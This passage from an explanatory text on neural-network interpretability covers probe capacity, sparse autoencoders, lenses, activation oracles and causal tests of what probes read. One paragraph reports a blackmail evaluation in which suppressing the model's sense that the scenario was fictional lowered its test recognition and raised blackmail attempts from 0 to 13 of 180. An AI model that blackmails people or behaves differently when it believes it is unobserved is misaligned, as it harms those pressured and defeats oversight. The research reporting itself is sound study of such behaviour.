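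Garg and colleagues require one fixed linear readout to measure every feature's strength to within a tolerance ε, whichever k features are active. The guarantee must therefore cover the combinations with the worst cross-talk. In the example, the 51 features that overlap most with a given probe would together produce a reading of about 3.3 for an inactive feature, although a random combination would almost never do this.

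Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough, because k contributions of that size can't add up to more than ε. Overlaps between random directions in d dimensions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. In total, this construction needs on the order of k² log m dimensions.

The harder part of the proof shows that no cleverer arrangement can avoid nearly quadratic growth. A table of the overlaps between m probes and m features has values near 1 on its diagonal, and its rank can't exceed d. A known theorem says that such a table must contain sizeable entries off the diagonal if d is too small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large enough subset of the features, so each of these subsets contains a pair that interferes. With that many pairs, at least one feature must have 2k others that interfere with one of the probes. At least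 k of them push the reading in the same direction, and activating those k breaks the guarantee. The number of dimensions therefore has to grow at least as fast as

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

The bound also holds for readouts that add a constant and then apply an increasing function such as the sigmoid, because neither step changes which inputs score higher.

Vompa asks for less. He takes any one combination of k features, draws the feature directions at random, and asks for all the readings to be within the tolerance with high probability. Leaving out noise, his condition is

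d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k log m, because cross-talk from a typical combination mostly cancels. This condition comes from a conservative bound, so for his tests he used a more precise estimate of the failure rate, which treats the cross-talk as normally distributed. He compared the estimate with 40,000 simulated inputs per setting, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, and the two were close when failures were rare. The simulations also used random directions, so they check the mathematics and say little about real networks.

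Nonlinear decoders can use the fact that only a few features are active. One method, *basis pursuit*, finds the set of feature strengths that reproduces the activation vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers every combination of k features exactly with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k).

The list of 55 apparent features shows why a nonlinear decoder can do so well. If the list contains all 51 true features and there is no residual, a researcher can fit the 55 directions to the 4,096 activations. The fit gives the true features a strength of 1 and the four false ones a strength of 0, because the true features account for the false ones' apparent activity.

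This table applies the formulas to 51 active features out of a million. The first two rows use a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random directions fail. The last row uses a constant of 2, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical.

| Readout | What it must read correctly | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination | 670,000 |
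| Linear | One given combination, with high probability | 7,800 |
| Sparse nonlinear | Every combination | 1,000 |

With 4,096 dimensions, the example model falls between the last two rows, which fits the four false readings. The first figure is what the simple construction needs, and a better arrangement might need less. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear recovery of 100 active features out of a million takes about 20,000 dimensions. That number is less certain than the growth rate because they set the unknown constant in the lower bound to 1.

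In all three results, the number of possible features matters much less than the number active at once. Going from one million to two million possible features raises the requirement in the second row by about 280 dimensions, whereas doubling the number of active features doubles it. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation vector. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 dimensions and ten million possible features, no method can guarantee a unique answer when more than about 185 are active, though that figure also depends on the constant.

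The worst-case result would matter little if real texts activated features in random combinations. They don't.

### Features that occur together

Some words tend to appear together, as "December", "snow" and "presents" do in texts about Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such patterns affect feature directions. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained small networks to compress these lists into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

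The networks often gave related words similar directions. As a result, "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", which usually improved the reconstruction because the two words tend to occur together. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled. In networks with 200 dimensions, words clustered clearly by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

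Helpful interference is still a problem for a probe that should detect one thing. Suppose ten features related to Christmas are active and each has an overlap of 0.1 with the probe. Together they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as Christmas itself would. Texts about December that aren't about Christmas would then regularly cause false alarms. The k/d formula would not predict these, because an overlap of 0.1 between random directions is more than six standard deviations from zero.

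Training a probe on labelled texts can reduce this problem. If the training set includes texts about December but not Christmas, the probe can learn to subtract the December direction. Without such texts, nothing in the training data would teach the probe to separate Christmas from December, and a difference-of-means probe would include part of the December direction. It is therefore worth collecting negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones.

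Barin Pacela and colleagues tested probes on combinations of features that were left out of the training data, using artificial activations generated from known features. For example, feature 1 might occur with feature 2 in training, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A probe for feature 1 could do well in training by relying partly on feature 2. With 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, linear probes were 68% accurate on the new combinations. A sparse decoder that first learned the feature directions from at least 1,000 examples was 88% accurate.

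Prieto and colleagues studied networks that compressed lists of words, and Barin Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data, so neither result shows how much interference affects a particular probe in a large language model. But both suggest that errors will occur mostly on unusual combinations of features, and a test set with the same patterns as the training set would miss them.

### When the feature directions are unknown

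The capacity results for sparse decoders assume that the decoder is given every feature's direction. For a real network, researchers have to estimate these directions, collectively called a dictionary, from the activations.

Barin Pacela and colleagues separated the problem of learning a dictionary from that of using it by giving one decoder the true dictionary. That decoder was about 97% accurate on new combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. A decoder that had to learn its dictionary beat linear probes by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features, but fell behind them with more. At 10,000 features, the strengths it recovered correlated only weakly with the true ones, at about 0.3. The researchers conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle. They may be right, but a shortage of data could explain part of the failure, because they used 5,000 training examples at every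 size. With 10,000 features, each one was active in only about five examples.

Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary and a fast decoder together, did no better than linear probes in these tests. The preprint attributes this to their dictionaries, because replacing the fast decoder with a slower, more exact one hardly helped. The abstract of the published version attributes it to the fast decoder and reports that exact decoding helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. Until this disagreement is resolved, the figure of 1,000 dimensions in the table above describes what is possible with perfect knowledge of the features.

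An ordinary probe avoids this problem because it needs labels for only one property. It can learn weights that reduce cross-talk from other features even if nobody has identified those features.

### A few very large values

The estimate of k/d also assumes that active features have similar strengths. In trained transformers, a few units take values far larger than the rest, usually at only a few tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these *massive activations* arise in the MLP of one layer, where values at the affected tokens jump to several hundred times those in the previous layer. The residual stream then carries them to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models from four families and found that a single value in the input to that MLP controls whether massive activations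 appear at a token.

Changing a network's architecture may not remove its massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the model's answer. Training recreated the massive activation inside the new channel, again at the start of the text and in a fixed dimension. The paper presents this as evidence that massive activations serve a function. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that image-recognition transformers also have them, and that they still emerge without residual connections but largely fail to spread to later layers.

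Suppose one such unit has a value of 1,000 at the first token, and the probe points in a random direction. The probe's weight on that unit is typically about 1/64, so the unit adds roughly 16 to a reading in which the signal is 1. If the value is the same for every text, the probe's constant b can cancel this addition. But if the value varies by 1%, the reading varies by about 0.16, which is more than all the cross-talk from 51 ordinary features.

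Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a text of 100 tokens, a value of 1,000 at the first token adds 10 to the unit's average, and so about 0.16 to the mean reading. In a text of 200 tokens, it adds half as much, so the probe's score would depend on the length of the text.

Large values also distort comparisons between whole activation vectors. If two vectors share a value of 1,000 in one unit, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length 7.1, their cosine is 0.99995. They would seem almost identical even if the texts that produced them had no other features in common. One unit with a large variance can likewise dominate the first component in principal component analysis.

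Rounding error is also uneven in this case. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, so rounding can change the unit's value by up to 2 and a typical reading by 0.03. That is about 30 times the earlier estimate of 0.001, but still less than the cross-talk.

Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length, so at a token with a value of 1,000, all the other features shrink to about 1/140 of their usual size. Vompa points out that this doesn't affect the ratio of signal to interference, because both change by the same factor. But a fixed threshold of 0.5 would no longer suit both these tokens and ordinary ones.

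These problems are fairly easy to avoid once a researcher knows about them. She can plot each unit's largest value before training a probe, leave out the first token, or drop the affected units from the probe's input. Linear discriminant analysis also gives less weight to a unit that varies a lot within each class, provided the training texts show that variation. A difference-of-means probe is more vulnerable to a few extreme values.

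## Can activations be read without naming the concept in advance?

A probe detects only the property that its training examples are labelled for. A researcher who trains probes for cats and for Christmas learns nothing about other properties of the text, even if the activations represent them clearly. This is a problem if she wants to discover an unexpected property, because nobody will have collected labelled examples of it.

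Several readout methods don't require naming a concept in advance. They all work on a copy of the activation vector but differ in what they do with the copy.

| Readout | Output | What happens to the copied vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Short list of active directions from a large learned set | A small separate network processes it |
| Lens | Ranked list of tokens | Software multiplies it by fixed matrices |
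| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | Software inserts it into a second run of a language model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Description in sentences | One language model describes it and another rebuilds it from the description |

### From a vector to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z:

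z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of z are called latents, and most of them are zero for any given input. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

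|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises long lists, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose training has found the four directions below. The encoder projects the earlier vector for "The cat sleeps", (2.8, 0.4), onto each direction and subtracts 0.5 from each result.

| Direction | Meaning | Projection | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | cat | 2.0 | 1.5 |
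| (0.8, −0.6) | present tense | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | past tense | −2.0 | 0 |
| (0.28, −0.96) | question | 0.4 | 0 |

The list is now "cat, present tense". Subtracting 0.5 removed the false reading for "question", which was interference from the two active features. It also made the true readings too small, so the reconstruction is (2.1, 0.3). Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU leaves every value above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 and TopK with k = 2 would both reconstruct this vector exactly.

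For Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 directions, with between 80 and 320 active on a typical vector. The directions come without names. To name one, the researchers collected up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini describe what they had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the direction. Half of them did, at various strengths, so the test was fairer than one using only the strongest examples.

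Running the encoder on copied activations does not affect the model. Researchers sometimes also intervene by putting the reconstruction back into the model to see how much worse its predictions get.

### Would random directions score as well?

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 features, each with a known random direction in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. For one of these designs, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a learned direction. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the true directions.

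When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features are therefore hard to discover this way. The test was hard, since the rule of thumb from the previous section suggests about 200 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the test wasn't impossible.

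The researchers then compared trained autoencoders with versions that had random parts, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one design with about 160 active latents.

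| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy with 1 latent | Accuracy with 5 latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The accuracy columns come from probes limited to the one or five latents most related to a concept. The editing score comes from an intervention and measures whether changing latents can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French. In the test of descriptions, the trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one held near its random start scored 0.88.

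The paper's claim that the random versions "match" trained ones is too strong. Across several layers and models, training gave a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Because guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, the gap between 0.72 and 0.66 is bigger than it looks.

The version held near its random start was also not fully random, because its encoder was free to learn and its directions could move partway toward features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, compared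 with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

The random encoder's result is harder to dismiss. Each of its latents responds to a random projection of the activations, yet the best-fitting latent for a concept still classifies 64% of texts correctly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit any concept by chance. That seems right, so anyone who finds a "deception latent" by searching a dictionary should check how well the best latent from a random encoder would do.

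One reply to these results is that groups of latents, rather than single ones, may represent a concept. Korznikov and colleagues point to the tests with five latents, where the best random version trailed by only 3% to 8%. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. Shi and colleagues add that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents, so the number of latents may differ from the number of features.

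### Autoencoders against plain probes

If a dictionary's directions are close to the model's real concepts, they should help with ordinary classification, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including one on whether a headline made the front page. They used the activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the autoencoder probes, they trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. The plain methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activations directly.

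For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that scored best on validation data, once from the plain methods alone and once with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the plain methods alone. Adding them also did not improve the average at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples, or with any share of positives from 5% to 95%. Autoencoder probes did worse on average than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts.

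Named latents helped explain some failures. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one described as responding to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could also identify misleading patterns in the training data.

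Tillman and Mossing (2025) got better results with GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They took each latent's highest value in the text and trained a probe on the 1,000 most useful latents. With enough examples, this probe generally beat a plain probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. It did worse than the plain probe at classifying film reviews when there were few examples.

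The autoencoder probe had an advantage here because it used every token, while the plain probe used only one. Tillman and Mossing tried giving the plain probe the highest value of each raw coordinate across tokens, but this made it worse. That isn't surprising, since a coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning of its own. They didn't compare their method with an attention probe, which can also use every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked at probes on several tokens, a better plain baseline did about as well as the autoencoder. So much of the gain in the GPT-4o study probably came from using more tokens. Sparsity contributed little, since the probe did about as well on the encoder's values before most of them became zero.

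Tillman and Mossing also tested probes trained only on English texts or only on conversations. In two of four cases, the autoencoder probe did worse on new kinds of text than a plain probe that scored the same on familiar text. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, though more favourable to autoencoders on the datasets they used.

A plain probe is a sensible first choice for a property with labelled examples. It also takes far less computation than running a full autoencoder. In the example model, a linear probe takes 8,192 operations per token, while an encoder with 131,072 latents takes about a billion. However, a monitor that uses only ten JumpReLU latents can compute those ten and skip the rest. In the GPT-4o study, ten latents were enough for competitive results on harassment with the largest training set.

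### Translating a vector into tokens

The *logit lens*, an older technique, takes W_U, the final matrix from which a language model gets its token scores, and applies it early, to the vector after an intermediate layer:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position.

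The logit lens relies on every layer representing a concept along the same direction as the last layer. Suppose the last layer represents "cat" along (1, 0), but the layer being read represents it along (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier table. The logit lens then uses the first coordinate as the score for "cat", so it wrongly scores "The dog sleeps" (1.6) higher than "The cat slept" (−0.4).

The *Jacobian lens* corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in research at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In this case, the inputs are the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and the outputs are the final residual stream at the same token or a later one, t′. The lens averages this table over 1,000 prompts and all such pairs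 of positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If the later layers turned (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0), J_ℓ would make the same change. The cat scores would then be 0 for "The dog sleeps" and 2 for "The cat slept". Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt.

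In effect, the lens is a set of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary, that needs no labelled examples. Building the lens requires gradients, but reading with it is passive because it only involves multiplying a copied vector by matrices. The *tuned lens*, an earlier alternative, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. According to the Anthropic team, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

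### What the lens showed, and what interventions added

The Anthropic team gave Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" high, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top result was 21, then 42 in later layers, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

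These lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In later layers, about 25 lens directions were typically active at once, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so the lists leave out most of the vector. A word can also appear because it is related to something in the text. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the list included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

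To test whether the model used "spider", the researchers measured the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped them. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, this kind of swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, because the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the animals would simply have inserted a new answer. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number.

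The researchers also built a difference-of-means probe for each unstated concept without using the lens. They split the probe's direction into a combination of 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the lens part at its original value. Most of what such a probe reads therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

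A concept that the lens finds can also affect the model's output in some tasks but not in others. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model named French as the language, and its example of an author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

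The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when Sonnet was asked how many characters a line had. So when the lens doesn't show some information, that isn't evidence that the model lacks it.

The blackmail test described earlier also used this lens. Removing the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words cut the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in the large majority of runs, giving ethical reasons.

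The early layers may lack content of this kind, or the lens may fail there. To check without the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and measured how close the resulting activation was to that of each country. In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model onward, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. This suggests that something changes at that depth, but the early layers could still hold concepts the lens can't read.

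The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, includes a small example on an open model.

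### Descriptions in sentences

A reader given a list of tokens has to guess how they fit together. "Cat", "sleep" and "not" could mean that the cat isn't asleep or that something other than the cat is asleep. Some newer readouts pass the activation vector to a language model, which produces sentences instead.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Suppose a researcher has copied the vector at the last token of "The cat sat on the". In a separate run, she gives the oracle the question "Which animal is this text about?" and a placeholder token, and a hook writes the copied vector into the residual stream at the placeholder. This intervenes in the second run but doesn't affect the original one, so the method is passive with respect to the model under study. Barez and colleagues cover two related methods, Patchscopes, which uses the language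 model itself to explain its vectors, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to explain them.

Developers train an oracle on questions with known answers. They record activations on texts whose content they know and adjust the oracle to make the correct answers more probable. The researcher can then ask about concepts that had no labels of their own. But for a question such as "What is the model planning?", there may be no known answers to train on, so the oracle has to generalise from questions about the text.

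An oracle's answer can be fluent but wrong because a language model can produce a plausible sentence from very little information. For the cat sentence, the oracle might output "a cat sitting on a mat in a cosy living room". The cat may come from the activations and the living room from similar stories in the oracle's training data, but a reader can't tell this from the wording alone.

An oracle can also give a correct answer that the model itself hasn't computed. Suppose the vector in the spider example contains "spider" but the model hasn't yet worked out the number of legs. Asked for the number, the oracle could read "spider", recall that spiders have eight legs, and answer "8". Flexible probes have the same problem, but it is more serious for an oracle, which can use a whole language model to work out the answer.

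A *natural language autoencoder* uses one language model to turn the vector h into a description and a second to turn the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|², so it needs no questions or answers. A sparse autoencoder is also trained on reconstruction error, but it represents h as a list of latents instead of text. Ordinary gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which samples several descriptions and rewards those that lead to a smaller error.

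This signal rewards descriptions that help the second model, whether or not they are true. If the second model ignores the living room, inventing one doesn't lower the reward. The two models could also develop private meanings for words, such as using "cosy" for the present tense. The reconstruction would then be good, but the description would mislead a human reader.

Some of these errors are easy to test for. A researcher can insert a vector from an unrelated text. If the oracle still answers "a cat", the answer came from the question or from a learned tendency to say so. She can also delete "in a cosy living room" from a description and rebuild the vector. If the reconstruction error stays the same, the reconstruction provides no evidence for the living room.

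## Does an accurate reading show that the model uses the information?

An accurate reading shows only that a property can be *decoded*, meaning that some function can extract it from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, which would mean that the network's output *depends* on the property. A third claim, stronger than decodability, is that the network *represents* the property as such, so that the probe doesn't have to work it out from something else.

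Suppose that, for the cat and dog sentences in the earlier table, the rest of the network outputs "meow" whenever the cat reading, 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2, is above 1, and uses nothing else. A probe along (0.8, −0.6) still reads the tense of all four sentences perfectly. Removing the tense direction from the activations moves "The cat sleeps" from (2.8, 0.4) to (1.2, 1.6), but its cat reading is still 2.0. The output stays the same for all four sentences, so it doesn't depend on tense, even though the probe can decode tense from the activations.

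A nonlinear probe can decode the earlier property "a cat in the present or a dog in the past" even though the activations represent only the animal and the tense, because the probe itself combines them.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found something similar in a real model, Pythia-6.9B, early in its training. After 512 steps, a probe distinguished singular from plural subjects more accurately than the model's own choice of verb form did. The paper's explanation is that activations can separate the two along a direction that the model's final matrix doesn't yet use.

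Because "encode" can mean any of these things, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, sets three conditions for using the word. A linear probe must recover the right answer. The probe must also give the opposite answer when a minimal edit to the question reverses the right one, which rules out a probe that responds only to wording. Control readouts of the same form, including one along a random direction, must stay at chance. These conditions are sensible, but they concern decoding and representation, and a model could meet all of them without using the information to produce its answers.

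### Random labels as a control

A probe trained to predict each word's part of speech might read a grammatical property from the activations, or it might identify the word "cat" and memorise that "cat" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise.

They randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels, with roughly the same frequencies as the real labels. Every occurrence of a word had the same label, whatever its role in the sentence, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label, and it can only guess at words missing from the training set. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

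These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a large MLP added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The MLP's tiny advantage on the real labels is therefore not evidence of nonlinear grammatical structure in ELMo. But even the linear probe can memorise a lot, since it got 71% of the random labels right.

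Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, and a suitable penalty on large weights also helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control labels attached every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The one-layer MLP did slightly better on these arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

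Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

A control task is useful only if it tests for a shortcut that the probe could take. For the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on written reasoning, the likely shortcut was position. Activations from early in the reasoning led to a right answer more often when copied into another run, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate.

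| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B, mean AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The real probes beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks in both models, so they read more than position. But on one task, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.52 and did slightly worse than the control that used one label per position.

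### What an untrained network adds

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn random labels. If so, a probe should do about equally well on them whichever activations it reads. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this with GPT-2 and a copy whose weights were reset to random values. An MLP probe's accuracy on random part-of-speech labels was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the reset one. A logistic regression probe's accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the reset one.

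Accuracy on a control task therefore depends partly on how clearly the activations show which word is present. Low selectivity may mean that the probe is too flexible, or that the layer preserves word identity well, so it is risky to compare layers or models by selectivity, including the two layers of ELMo. Comparing two probes on the same layer is safer but can also mislead. Li and colleagues' own method trains a short artificial prompt that makes GPT-2 itself output the label. This probe had the lowest selectivity of the three they tested, but on the reset network it was barely better than always giving the most common label, which suggests that the probe learned very little by itself.

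The reset network is also a useful baseline in its own right. These are the MLP probe's accuracies on real labels:

| Property | Trained GPT-2 | Reset GPT-2 | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Type of phrase | 82.1% | 45.2% | 35.7% |
| Type of named entity | 88.4% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| Role in the sentence's meaning | 84.1% | 53.1% | 33.4% |
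| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 87.1% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

A network with random weights still gives each word its own embedding, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns. Training the network accounts for about 46 of the probe's 94 points on identifying parts of speech, and only 9 of its 87 points on judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

But a high score on the reset network doesn't mean the trained model ignores the property. For example, word identity is easy to read from an untrained network, and a language model could hardly work without using it.

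### Removing what the probe reads

Control tasks and untrained networks can't show whether the output depends on a property, because neither changes the forward pass. The usual causal test removes the probe's direction during the run. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The original probe now gives every text the same score. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher measures how much the network's accuracy on its task drops. Researchers commonly take a large drop as evidence that the network depends on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

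*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applies this test to two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. To close "([{" correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could also read the nesting depth, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1 point.

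Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models encode depth but don't use it for prediction. However, their interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer's attention goes. A safer conclusion is that the models could do without those directions where the researchers removed them. Even if the removal caused no loss at all, it would show that depth was unnecessary only if depth could no longer be read afterward.

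### Refit the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether the information is really gone. The study used three artificial tasks in which a network reads a sequence and gives an answer at every position:

- In *parity*, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In *permutations*, each symbol rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the answer is which of the six possible orders they are now in.
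- In *brackets*, the answer is how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

Jiang trained five types of network (transformer, LSTM, GRU, Mamba and Mamba-2) four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks. All had four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

The check is to train a probe on a layer, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and train a new probe on the result. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. Probes for properties with more than two values have several directions, and removing all of them at once didn't stop a new probe from reading the property.

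Jiang explains this with two units that both hold the same yes-or-no value y, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first unit. Removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads y from the second unit just as well. If the later layers read the first unit, the network's accuracy collapses even though the second unit still holds y. If they read the second unit, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends completely on y.

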